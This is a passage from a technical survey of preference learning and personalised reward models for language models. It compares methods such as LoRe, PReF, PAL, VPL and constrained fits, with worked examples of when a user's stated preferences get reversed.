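Annotators disagree often enough for this to matter. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, and the experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs.

Jha then looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. This selection favours easy pairs. On the whole dataset, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how Jha combined the labels when two people in a group disagreed. Results were similar in a second dataset, where a benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited chose opposite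 winners on 8.5% of 246 pairs.

These disagreements hardly show in averages. Both groups' labels ranked the six models in the same order. Jha calculates that the rankings matched partly because there were so few models, and that switching groups would change a ten-model ranking with a probability of 0.86. A developer who saw only the six-model ranking could not tell that the groups had chosen opposite winners for about one pair in eleven. Similarly, a reward model can predict the pool's choices well on average and still get one user's pairs wrong.

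Few datasets allow this kind of check. In PRISM, no two people judge the same conversation, so one cannot compare their answers to the same question. Another widely used dataset, HelpSteer2, contains only combined scores without annotators' identities.

### The case for pooling

One reason to pool comparisons is that a single one is weak evidence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people make these judgements under time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds fatigue, ambiguity and differences in expertise. The Bradley–Terry model allows for slips, since it always gives the lower-scoring response some chance of being chosen.

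Pooling averages out such errors and reduces the number of questions each person has to answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the variation due to hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every option, then under mild conditions pooled training ranks the options by their average usefulness. Pooling therefore suits a group of people who want roughly the same thing and sometimes misjudge it, but it is a poor fit for the Pell Grant example because low-income students differ from the rest about that option in particular.

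Noothigattu and colleagues also point out that the model originally described one decision maker who perceives values imprecisely, so pooling treats a whole group as that one person. They cite a kidney-exchange study that pooled online workers' judgements about which patients should have priority. A food-rescue project they cite, by contrast, fitted a separate model to each stakeholder and combined the predictions by Borda count.

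Noothigattu and colleagues also defend outvoting. In one example, the data contain 100 comparisons a > b, one b > c and one c > a. No comparison directly contradicts another, but together they form a cycle, and the authors think it better to put a above b than to make all three options equal. The fitted model gives a > b a probability of 99%, and b > c and c > a about 9% each. This is a sensible summary of a group, but if the user has made only one comparison, and it is b > c or c > a, the model reverses the user's entire stated preference.

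If a user accidentally chooses a over b, and the data also contain b > c and c > a, a merger that preserves a > b must drop one of the other two comparisons, so the mistake also changes where c is ranked. A priority rule should therefore have some way to catch mistakes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically inconsistent labels as errors and removes them, but keeps differences in rating that leave the preferred response ahead. In its example, two annotators both rate the better response "good", but one rates the worse response "normal" and the other rates it "bad". For a single user, the clearest sign of a mistake is a cycle among their own comparisons.

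Raters' data can also suggest which of the user's statements to check. Suppose that 95% of raters really prefer b to a, that the user is as likely as any rater to share that preference, and that people's choices match their real preferences four times in five. If the user chooses a once, the odds that they really prefer it are 20 to 95, a probability of about 17%, so the choice is more likely to be a slip. If they choose a three times and any slips are independent, the odds rise to 320 to 95, a probability of about 77%. In a pool of thousands of raters, however, three more choices barely change the scores, and b still scores higher than a.

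## Reward models fitted to individual users

A personalised reward model gives each user some parameters and learns everything else in advance, mostly from other raters. A user's few comparisons hardly affect the shared scores in pooled training, but here they only have to determine a handful of numbers or a short description. The other raters' data then determine what these imply for pairs the user has never compared.

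| Approach | Learned in advance | Set for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Several reward functions | A weight for each function |
| Mixture of prototypes | Several typical sets of tastes | A position among them |
| Inferred vector | An encoder and a reward model | The encoder's output for the user's comparisons |
| Judge model | A language model that compares or scores responses | A written persona, past choices or writing samples |

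All four approaches fill the user's gaps. They differ in whether anything makes the filled-in scores agree with what the user has already said.

### Weighted sums of shared rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, score a response y to a prompt x for user u as

r(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + … + w_B R_B(x, y),

where R₁ to R_B are reward functions that everyone shares. The weights belong to the user, cannot be negative and add up to 1. One function might reward brevity and another references, although the method learns the functions from data and does not name them.

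Training fits the functions and the raters' weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss. It averages the loss within each rater first, so a rater with many comparisons counts no more than one with few. For a new user, the developer freezes the functions and looks for the weights that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−w · δ)),

where the sum runs over the user's comparisons and δ lists how far the chosen response leads on each function. Raters' comparisons do not appear in this sum. They influence the result only through the functions, so adding more raters does not automatically outvote the user.

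In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) use the same weighted sum but let the weights take any value, so a user can have a negative weight on a quality that most people like. Their method, PReF, keeps the weights from growing too large by adding a penalty of β/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss.

PReF also chooses which questions to ask. After each answer, it looks for the pair of responses whose predicted difference in reward is most uncertain. In one test, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

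If the user has supplied only one comparison, PReF always gets it right, provided the two responses differ on at least one function. With several comparisons, either method can reverse one of them even when some set of weights fits them all. The following example is a derivation. Suppose there are two functions, one for brevity and one for references, and a user has made four choices:

| Choices | Lead of the chosen response on brevity | Lead on references |
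|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 0 |
| One | −1 | 1 |

Weights of 1/3 for brevity and 2/3 for references put the chosen response ahead in all four comparisons. But LoRe's loss is lowest with weights of about 0.58 for brevity and 0.42 for references, and these weights put the rejected response ahead by 0.16 in the last comparison. Because the weights must add up to 1, the leads are small, and widening three of them reduces the loss by more than correcting the fourth.

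The result depends on the scale of the functions. If both gave scores one and a half times as large, the best fit would rank all four pairs correctly. PReF reverses the last comparison if β is above about 0.72 and preserves it if β is lower. Setting β to predict new choices well across many users does not ensure that it is low enough to preserve this user's comparison. The next section covers cases in which no weights can reproduce the user's order.

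### Mixtures of prototypes

Chen and Rege (2024), in *PAL*, started from the *ideal point* model, in which each user has a favourite point in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever response lies closer to it. Their method learns several prototype points from the raters and places each user at a weighted average of them:

z = w₁q₁ + … + w_B q_B

r(x, y) = −‖f(e(x, y)) − f(z)‖²

Here e(x, y) is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the prompt and response, and f is a small neural network. The minus sign makes closer responses score higher. Training fits f, the prototypes and the raters' weights. For a new user, only the weights are fitted, again by minimising the loss on that user's comparisons.

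In a second version of PAL, the ideal point changes with the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that this version is mathematically a weighted sum of shared rewards, so the example with brevity and references also applies to it.

The first version can fail to represent a user's preferences. Suppose that responses differ only in length, that f leaves the points unchanged, and that short, medium and long answers lie at 0, 2 and 4. A user who prefers short answers to medium ones must have a point below 1, and one who prefers long answers to medium ones must have a point above 3. Someone might well have both preferences, wanting either a quick answer or a thorough one, but no point on this line meets both conditions. A space with more dimensions could represent this user if the prototypes were in suitable places.

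### Inferring a vector from the user's comparisons

Weighted sums and prototypes both require a small optimisation for each new user. *Variational preference learning*, or VPL, replaces it with an encoder, a network that reads the user's comparisons and returns a vector z describing their tastes. The method comes from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). In the notation of Bose and colleagues, with D for the user's comparisons, it computes

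z = Q(D) and r(x, y) = R(e(x, y), z).

Training fits the encoder Q and the reward model R together on the raters' data. It also adds noise to the raters' vectors so that R learns to give sensible scores for vectors that no rater has. For a new user, the software runs Q once and passes the resulting vector to R.

Lee and colleagues combine this idea with shared reward functions in their variational reward factorization (VRF). Their encoder turns each comparison i into a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The software then finds the user's weights in three steps:

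1. Average the means, giving more certain comparisons more influence: μ = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²). The user's variance is 1/Σ(1/σᵢ²), so it shrinks as comparisons accumulate.
2. Measure the squared distance Wₖ² from the user's distribution to each of K shared distributions, one for every reward function. This distance takes account of differences in both mean and spread.
3. Give function k a weight proportional to exp(−Wₖ²/τ), where τ is a constant, and scale the weights to add up to 1.

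The user's score is the same weighted sum as in LoRe, but no step compares it with the user's choices. For the user who chose brevity three times and references once, suppose the encoder places each brevity choice at −1 and the references choice at 1, all with the same variance, so the average is −0.5. Suppose also that the shared distributions for brevity and references are centred on −1 and 1, with the same spread as the user's. With τ = 1, the weights are about 0.88 for brevity and 0.12 for references. The score then gets the fourth comparison wrong by 0.76 points, a larger error than LoRe's.

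VRF also lowers its confidence when the shared functions disagree about a pair. Before converting the predicted lead to a probability, it divides the lead by a number that grows with the disagreement. This brings the probability closer to 50% but never changes which response is ahead, so it cannot correct a reversal.

VRF saves time by skipping the optimisation. Lee and colleagues report that it finds a user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds once a language model has processed the comparisons, while LoRe, PReF and PAL take between 83 and 114 milliseconds. For a million users, VRF would take less than 10 minutes and PReF more than 30 hours.

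An encoder may also respond weakly to more evidence. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's vectors hardly changed when given more comparisons. In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, VPL scored 80% with either 10 or 20 answers from a user, while PReF's score rose from 83% to 85%. A user who tried to correct such a model by stating more preferences might see little effect.

### When a population prior outweighs the user

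Another way to combine the two kinds of data is to treat the raters' preferences as evidence about what a new user is likely to prefer. This evidence is used to form a *prior*, a probability distribution over the user's possible scores before the user has said anything. The user's statements then update it. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in the user's preferences, but the prior also affects pairs that the user has compared, as the following derivation shows.

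Let d be the user's score for a minus their score for b. Suppose that across the population d is normally distributed with mean −2 and variance 1, so most people prefer b. If the user states n times that a is better than b, the most probable value of d minimises

(d + 2)²/2 + n log(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

d = −2 + n σ(−d).

| Times the user has stated a > b | Best estimate of d | Probability of choosing a at that estimate |
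|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 12% |
| 1 | −1.23 | 23% |
| 2 | −0.67 | 34% |
| 3 | −0.29 | 43% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 56% |

After one statement, the model still ranks b above a. Four statements produce a tie, and only a fifth puts a ahead.

The model's assumptions justify treating a single choice of a as more likely to be a slip than a real preference, as in the earlier example where 95% of raters preferred b. Here, that choice raises the probability that the user really prefers a from about 2% to about 9%.

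The assumption that a statement is a noisy choice like any other is questionable. It may suit a quick click between two long responses, but not a considered instruction such as "I prefer brief answers", which few users would expect to have to repeat. It also means counting repeated statements as independent evidence, although a user who gives the same answer five times in a minute has probably made only one judgement.

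By the same calculation, if the prior has mean −m and variance v, the user needs more than 2m/v statements. Two would be enough if v were 4 instead of 1, but the user would need 41 if people varied less and v were 0.1. More raters make the estimates of m and v more accurate, but they do not shrink v unless people are alike. As raters are added, the number of statements needed therefore levels off, whereas under pooled training it keeps growing.

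PReF's penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero for each weight, which pulls every lead towards a tie rather than towards the raters' preference. VRF's prior is built from its shared distributions and pulls users towards common tastes. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy was highest when VRF's prior had a weight of 0.001 in the loss. Accuracy was lower with no prior and at a weight of 0.1, where they suggest that the prior may suppress information about the user.

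### Personas and examples for a judge model

A language model can also act as a judge if its prompt describes the user. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) builds such a prompt from past interactions. A language model first proposes reasons for the user's choices, then writes a persona from those reasons. The method adds a selection of informative past interactions, and the judge uses the whole prompt to compare new responses:

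choice = J(x, y₁, y₂, persona, examples).

A persona requires no numerical fitting to the user, who can read it and object to it. But it is a summary and can omit exceptions. For the user who chose brevity three times and references once, a model might write "prefers short answers", and a judge that followed this description would reverse the choice of references. Including that choice among the examples would make the reversal less likely but would not rule it out.

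Evidence from real conversations suggests that such summaries often claim more than the conversations support. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model extract lasting facts and preferences from people's chats, and human annotators checked them. Of the 1,225 cases that the annotators marked as uncertain, 53.9% overgeneralised from narrow evidence, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Language models also applied the extracted facts and preferences too widely, judging 40–60% of them relevant to a given prompt, while each human annotator chose about 20%.

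Unlike a model that gives each response a single score, a judge that compares responses in pairs can produce cycles, such as preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. The winner of a knockout tournament then depends on the first match, with c winning if a meets b first and a winning if b meets c first. A developer could replace the judge's answer with the user's wherever the user has compared the pair, but this is prioritized composition with the judge in place of the raters, and it can also create cycles.

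*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to score how closely responses match a user's writing. Given a prompt, two responses and one or a few samples of the user's text, the judge produces a chain of reasoning and a score for each response.

To make training pairs, Li and colleagues use other texts by the same author, or lightly reworded versions of the samples, as the better responses. The worse ones come from other authors or from a language model, which writes either loosely related text or imitations of the author's style. The judge first learns to reproduce reasoning and scores from a larger model. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of

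- +1 if the better response has the higher score;
- 0 if it does not;
- −1 if the output is in the wrong format.

This reward favours correct rankings for the authors in the training data. A new user supplies only writing samples, so the judge has no stated comparisons to preserve. How someone writes is also indirect evidence of what they like to read. A person who writes long emails may still want short answers from an assistant.

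### Accuracy on new comparisons

Researchers usually test these methods by fitting the model to some of each user's comparisons and counting how often it correctly predicts the rest. Bose et al. and Lee et al. both tested LoRe and a shared Bradley–Terry model without personalisation this way, on three datasets: PersonalLLM, with simulated users; TL;DR, with 40 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts; and PRISM. The table gives average accuracy for users inside and outside the training data.

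| Dataset | Shared model and LoRe, in Bose and colleagues | Shared model and LoRe, in Lee and colleagues | VRF, in Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 86.4% and 93.8% | 90.4% and 89.0% | 95.3% |
| TL;DR, 150 examples per training user | 63.7% and 66.5% | 60.9% and 61.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | 62.5% and 71.0% | 60.1% and 60.0% | 61.8% |

LoRe's 8.5-point advantage on PRISM disappears in the second study. The studies used different underlying models, and Bose and colleagues kept theirs frozen while Lee and colleagues retrained theirs, so the gain may depend on such choices. The results for PersonalLLM also favour weighted sums, because each simulated user's tastes are defined as a weighted sum of ten reward models. On the two datasets with real people, even VRF beats the shared model by only about two points in Lee and colleagues' tests.

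Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses, and PReF used the first 15 answers to fit that volunteer's weights. Each of the other 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's usual response and a version adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is direct evidence that a few answers can improve later responses for real users, but it does not show how the fitted weights ranked the first 15 pairs.

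#### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 2,830 questions, each from a different user and accompanied by a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On a five-point scale for meeting the user's needs, responses that followed the list averaged at least 4.84, while those that avoided it averaged at most 1.49.

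The highest accuracy was 75.94%, which Gemini-3-Flash achieved on questions about lifestyle and personal development. When given the user's list, the same model scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, depending on the subject, so the right choice was clear from information about what the user wanted. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may score higher.

The 75.94% figure also does not measure personalisation, because the model had no information about the user. It scored above 50% because many people's needs overlap with what makes any answer good. Ma, Gao and colleagues separately trained versions of VPL, PAL, SynthesizeMe and another personalised method, but none beat the best plain Bradley–Terry model, which scored 71.15% on the lifestyle questions without a user profile.

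The benchmark has one question per user, so it supplies no earlier comparisons to fit. Ma, Gao and colleagues had to adapt the methods, for example by replacing PAL's fitted weights with a network that predicts them from a profile. The results show how well a model can guess a user's needs without earlier comparisons from that user, which is only part of what these methods do when a user has stated preferences.

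#### Ratings from human annotators

Zhang and colleagues also studied whether reward models could predict how people rate personalised responses. Language models wrote responses using facts about real users, and three annotators compared each one with a generic response to the same prompt. The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones.

Reward models trained on these ratings reached a rank correlation of about 0.3 with them, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The best language models acting as judges reached about 0.37. The annotators' ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another, so the reward models were about as close to the human ratings as the annotators were to each other.

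The annotators were also rating responses meant for somebody else, and each reward model was shared, with no parameters for individual users. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the person a response is for should ideally judge it. Their result shows how hard it is to predict other people's opinions of a personalised response, but not how well a model fitted to one user would predict that user's own opinions.

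#### Six methods on the same task

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, September 2026) compared six personalised methods on the single task of explaining why a product or place would suit a particular user. The data came from Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews, with 3,000 test prompts from each. One of the methods, GPO, uses a network that reads a user's labelled examples alongside each new case.

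For each user, they took up to eight past reviews and generated many candidate texts for each review. In each comparison, the preferred candidate was the one whose wording was closer to the user's real text. After fitting, each method picked the best of 64 candidates for a new case. The table shows how closely its picks matched the user's real text, measured by ROUGE-L, which scores shared wording from 0 to 1.

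| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
| Small ranking model given a profile but no comparisons | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |

Ma, Zhang and Zhao's ranking model, in the last row, did about as well as VPL without any of the user's comparisons. SynthesizeMe's judge did no better overall than the same kind of judge without a persona.

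They then gave each user someone else's parameters or examples. This changed the average score by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, so fitting the model to the right person made almost no difference in this test.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao offer an explanation that limits how far this result extends. The language model had seen the user's profile when it wrote the 64 candidates, so all of them were already personalised, which left only the task of judging which came closest to what the user would have written. The comparisons also came from a formula for shared wording rather than from the users' choices. The swap does not prove that the methods ignored the user, because individual picks can change while the average stays the same. But it does show that a good score on such a test is no evidence that a method has learned how one user differs from others.

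### Agreement with the comparisons the user supplied

The main evaluations of LoRe, PReF and VRF, and the test of six methods, measure performance on new comparisons. Personalized RewardBench supplies no comparisons from the user. None of these studies reports how often the fitted model agrees with the comparisons the user supplied for fitting, so their results do not show how often personalisation reverses a stated preference.

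Accuracy on new comparisons doesn't show whether a model reproduces the choices a user has already made. For the user with four choices, LoRe's weights get three right and reverse the one about references. If nearly all of this user's later choices were also about brevity, the same weights would predict them almost perfectly despite that error. A model could also reproduce every choice the user has made and predict new ones no better than chance.

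After fitting, a developer could easily obtain the missing figure by scoring both responses in every supplied pair and counting the reversals, where the rejected response scores higher. In Bose and colleagues' version of PRISM, this would mean checking about four pairs per user. The share of users with at least one reversal would be more informative than the share of comparisons reversed. If 5% of comparisons were reversed, independently of one another, about 19% of users with four comparisons would have at least one reversal.

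If a method gives each response a fixed score, a count of zero is enough to establish preservation on the pairs checked. Fixed scores cannot form a cycle, so by the earlier lemma they also respect every preference that follows from the user's statements by transitivity. A judge that compares responses in pairs must also be checked for cycles. It may also need to be given each pair in both orders, since Ma, Gao and colleagues note that such judges can favour a response because of its position in the prompt.

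## Imposing the user's preferences as constraints on the reward

To rule out reversals during training, a developer can treat the user's comparisons as constraints instead of adding them to the loss. The fit then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over the raters' comparisons only, subject to

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ≥ m

for every pair the user has ranked, with m a positive margin. The user's comparisons determine which scores are allowed, and the raters' comparisons choose among them. This is the reward-model counterpart of a priority rule. Any solution preserves the user's preferences, because fixed scores cannot form a cycle.

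Without a margin there might be no best fit, since raters who disagreed with the user could push the lead of the user's preferred option ever closer to zero without reaching it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a margin of 0.0001 and learns reward weights from error-free preferences by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. By contrast, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) puts the margin inside the loss. This pushes the model towards wider leads, but enough opposing comparisons can still reverse a preference.

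### When the constraints have a solution

If the model can give each response any score, the constraints have a solution exactly when the user's statements contain no cycle. Suppose the user states a > b, b > c and c > a. Adding the three constraints gives 0 ≥ 3m, which is impossible, and any other cycle leads to the same kind of contradiction. If there is no cycle, we can list the responses so that each comes before everything the user ranks below it. Scores that decrease by m at each step down the list then satisfy every constraint.

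In practice, a reward model computes scores from shared features, so the constraints can be impossible to satisfy even when the user's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the score is a weight w times the length of the response, and that responses a, b and c have lengths 1, 0 and 2. A user who likes medium-length answers states a > b, which requires w to be positive, and a > c, which requires w to be negative. Nasipuri and colleagues give a similar example, in which a linear reward can produce only two of the six rankings of three responses.

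They test for such failures with Gordan's theorem. For each comparison, let δ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other. Some weights put every preferred response ahead unless the δs, multiplied by non-negative numbers that are not all zero, can add up to zero. In the example, the δs are 1 and −1, which add up to zero. The test for cycles is the special case in which every response has a feature of its own, because the δs can then cancel if and only if the comparisons contain a cycle.

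When the test fails, a developer can add a feature, such as the square of the length. The score 4 × length − 2 × length² is then 2 for response a and 0 for b and c. The developer can instead add a separate correction to each response's score, as Nasipuri and colleagues do. The smallest correction that satisfies both statements adds m to the score of a and sets w to 0. The user's preferences then hold, but length no longer affects the score of any new response.

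With many features and few statements, a solution almost always exists. The δs cannot cancel if none is a weighted sum of the others, so four comparisons rarely conflict in a model with hundreds of features. Nasipuri and colleagues imposed far more constraints, using unanimous and majority preferences instead of one user's. Their data had 768 features and 500 questions with four candidate statements each. Even without the corrections, their fitted weights reversed only 1.39% of these preferences.

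Limits on the weights can also rule out a solution. Without limits, weights that satisfy the constraints for one margin can be scaled up to satisfy them for any other. LoRe's weights must add up to 1, so they can't be scaled up this way. For the user who chose brevity three times and references once, let v be the weight on brevity. The chosen response scores v higher than the alternative in the brevity comparisons and 1 − 2v higher in the other. Both differences can reach the margin m only if m is at most 1/3. With a smaller margin, any v from m to (1 − m)/2 reproduces all four choices, whereas LoRe's own fit reversed one of them.

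### The length-and-format example

An additive score cannot represent the user who prefers short answers in prose and long answers in lists. If the score is one number for length plus another for format, the score of a short answer minus that of a long one is the same in both formats. The user's statements require this difference to be at least m in prose and at most −m in lists.

An interaction term solves this by letting the value of length depend on format. Brafman, Domshlak and Kogan (2012) proved in *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* that this works for every CP-net without a loop. The score needs one term per feature, and each term depends on that feature and its parents. In the dinner example, the score can give 2 points for fish soup and 1 point if the wine matches the soup. The four dinners then score 3, 2, 1 and 0, in the order the network implies.

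The method in *Unstructuring User Preferences* (Domshlak and Joachims, 2012) doesn't require knowing which features interact. It gives a weight to every combination of feature values, which is enough to represent any ranking, and chooses the smallest weights that satisfy the user's statements with a margin of 1. Ten two-valued features have 59,048 such combinations, but a mathematical shortcut called a kernel avoids the need to list them.

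With an interaction term, the length-and-format model can give the four kinds of answer any scores. The best constrained fit can be derived from the cycle that the four statements form. The leads around any cycle of scores add up to zero:

(short prose − long prose) + (long prose − long list) + (long list − short list) + (short list − short prose) = 0.

The user's two leads, the first and third, must each be at least m. The raters' leads, the second and fourth, therefore add up to −2m at most. If n raters support each of their statements, the loss is lowest when this total is exactly −2m and each lead is −m, because the loss rises faster and faster as a lead becomes more negative. The resulting scores are:

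| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Short prose | m/2 |
| Long list | m/2 |
| Long prose | −m/2 |
| Short list | −m/2 |

The fit satisfies both of the user's statements and reverses both of the raters', each by m. Keeping one of the raters' statements would increase the loss. With m = 1, each pair of opposing raters contributes about 2.63 to the loss when both leads are −1, as in the fit, and about 3.36 when the leads are 1 and −3.

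The prioritized consistent union also treats the two statements alike, as any neutral rule must by the earlier symmetry argument, but it omits both, leaving those pairs unranked. The reward model ranks long lists above long prose and short prose above short lists. Nobody stated either preference, and all the raters who compared these answers preferred the opposite. An assistant that shows only its highest-scoring answer could choose short prose or a long list under either method. The difference matters when the assistant must choose between long prose and a long list.

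If support is unequal, the result depends on the margin. Suppose 80 raters prefer long prose to long lists, and 60 prefer short lists to short prose:

| Margin | Lead of long prose over long list | Lead of short list over short prose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| 1 | −0.47 | −1.53 |

When the margin is below about 0.35, the fit keeps the better-supported statement and reverses only the other, as linear merging would. Larger margins reverse both statements. A developer who wants only to preserve the user's order should therefore keep the margin small.

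The constraint can also be written as a weight that depends on the number of raters. If the same number of raters, n, support each opposing statement, pooled training gives the same scores as the constraint when each of the user's comparisons has weight n × eᵐ. For m = 1, the weight is 272 for 100 raters and 2,718 for 1,000.

### Conditions on the prompt and on the response

A preference can depend on the prompt instead of on another feature of the response. Suppose the user wants short answers to coding questions and long answers to history questions, and the raters prefer lists for coding and prose for history. The combined preferences then have no cycle, and the best answer is a short list for a coding question and long prose for a history question.

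A reward model compares scores only between answers to the same prompt, so all the answers in a cycle would share the same question type. In a CP-net, question type would be a parent that no flip can change. Once the prompt is fixed, the preferences over length and format in this example no longer depend on any conditions, so an additive score is enough for each prompt. A cycle could still arise if the statements about a single feature conflicted.

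In the length-and-format example, the conditions refer to the response. Two answers to the same question can differ in format, so a chain of comparisons can change the format, then the length, then the format again. This can't happen if the user asks for a list and the assistant considers only lists, so the user's preference for long lists then applies without conflict.

Conditions on the prompt and on the response can be worded similarly, as in "when I ask for code, be brief" and "when the answer contains code, be brief." The developer needs to know which one the user means, because only a condition on the response can become part of a cycle between length and the presence of code.

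Preferences that depend on the prompt can still be impossible to satisfy if the reward model is too simple, even when they contain no cycle. Suppose a user prefers short answers to coding questions and long answers to history questions. If the model has one length weight for all prompts, these preferences require that weight to have opposite signs. To satisfy both, the model needs an interaction between prompt and length.

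### Keeping every score that fits

A constrained fit returns a single score function, which ranks or ties the pairs that neither the user nor the raters compared. Robust ordinal regression keeps every function that fits instead. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, start from a person's comparisons of a few options. They consider all the additive value functions that agree with those comparisons and never treat an improvement on a criterion as a loss. They then report two relations:

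- a is *necessarily* at least as good as b if every compatible function scores a at least as high as b.
- a is *possibly* at least as good as b if at least one compatible function does.

To test a pair, the method finds the smallest and largest values of U(a) − U(b) over all compatible functions U, both of which linear programming can find. The relation is necessary if the smallest value is at least zero, and possible if the largest value is at least zero.

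If the user states a > b, then a scores higher than b in every compatible function, so b is not possibly as good as a. The necessary relation is transitive and preserves the user's statements, but it can leave pairs unranked. As the user states more preferences, the necessary relation can only grow and the possible relation can only shrink.

For the LoRe user, weights take the place of value functions. If we require only that each chosen response score higher than the rejected one, the user's choices are compatible with any brevity weight v between 0 and 1/2. Suppose a new response leads another by 3 on references and trails it by 2 on brevity. Its total lead is 3 − 5v, which is positive for every compatible weight, so the preference is necessary. If it leads by only 1 on references and still trails by 2 on brevity, its total lead is 1 − 3v, which can have either sign, so the user's choices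 don't determine which response is preferred.

Any method that returns one score has to settle such a pair. *PREF-XAI* (2026) compares two ways of choosing weights compatible with the stated preferences. One maximises the smallest margin by which a preferred option outscores its alternative, and the other averages 10,000 randomly sampled sets of compatible weights. The table shows the result of each for the open pair, using the exact average instead of a sample. It also shows the result of using the compatible weights closest to those of raters who put a weight of 0.8 on brevity.

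| How the developer chooses v | v | Lead of the new response |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible smallest lead | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average of all compatible weights | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Closest to the raters' 0.8 | just below 1/2 | about −0.5 |

All three choices agree with everything the user said, yet they produce a tie, a win and a loss.

The necessary relation also depends on the kind of function the developer allows. If each response can receive any score, the relation contains only the user's statements and what follows from them by transitivity. When the statements do not imply a > b, one can add b > a without creating a cycle, so some compatible score puts b first. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) points out that, in general, a simpler model yields at least as many predictions as a richer one that contains it, provided both fit the statements. Some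 of those predictions come from the model's simplicity rather than the user's statements.

*Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (Wilson and George, 2024) applies the same idea to lexicographic models, which rank features by importance and use a less important one only to break ties. In its example, a traveller prefers a daytime economy flight with KLM to a night-time business flight with KLM, and considers the latter at least as good as a daytime economy flight with another airline, LAN. Every lexicographic model compatible with these preferences puts the airline first, so it ranks every KLM flight above every LAN flight. An additive score can fit both preferences without doing so. If KLM is worth 1 point, a daytime flight 10 and business class 9, a daytime business flight with LAN scores 19, while a night-time economy flight with KLM scores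 1.

Greco and colleagues let a person assign levels of confidence to comparisons. They compute a necessary relation from the most confident comparisons alone, then from those and the next level, and so on. A developer could put the user's statements on the top level and the raters' below. If adding a level leaves no compatible function, Greco and colleagues stop at the level above, as best-out does. In the length-and-format example, with an interaction term allowed, this discards both of the raters' statements. Each is possible given what the user said, but no function compatible with the user's statements satisfies both, so testing them separately would miss the conflict.

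### Priority in language-model training

Most recent methods for training language models under constraints do not protect individual comparisons. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, fit separate rewards to a target population and a protected group, then train a model to do as well as possible for the target population while keeping the protected group's average reward above a minimum. The user could take the place of the protected group, but their average reward can rise even when some of their preferences are reversed. For example, if a change raises the user's reward by 3 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, equally common prompt, the average rises by 1. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee does not cover individual prompts or responses. Their minimum also depends on where each prompt's scale starts, unlike a margin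 between two responses to the same prompt.

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives one objective priority over another, such as harmlessness over helpfulness. A language model scores its own responses on both. *SPA* applies the lexicographic rule to these scores, so the preferred response in each training pair is the more harmless one, or the more helpful one if they are equally harmless. Huang and colleagues note that fully optimising one objective before the other is impractical for neural networks, so they train on these pairs with an ordinary preference loss that only approximates strict priority.

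The weights in that loss weaken the priority further. The loss weights each pair in proportion to a power of the difference between the two responses' total scores. If the preferred response is one point more harmless and one point less helpful, the totals are equal and the pair has no weight, even though priority should decide such cases. On one dataset of risky requests, the method raised a Llama model's harmlessness score from 8.22 to 8.85 and its helpfulness score from 6.09 to 6.22. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 9.79 for harmlessness but only 3.20 for helpfulness. Strict priority for harmlessness would favour the model with ordinary fine-tuning, though most people would probably find the model trained with the method more useful.

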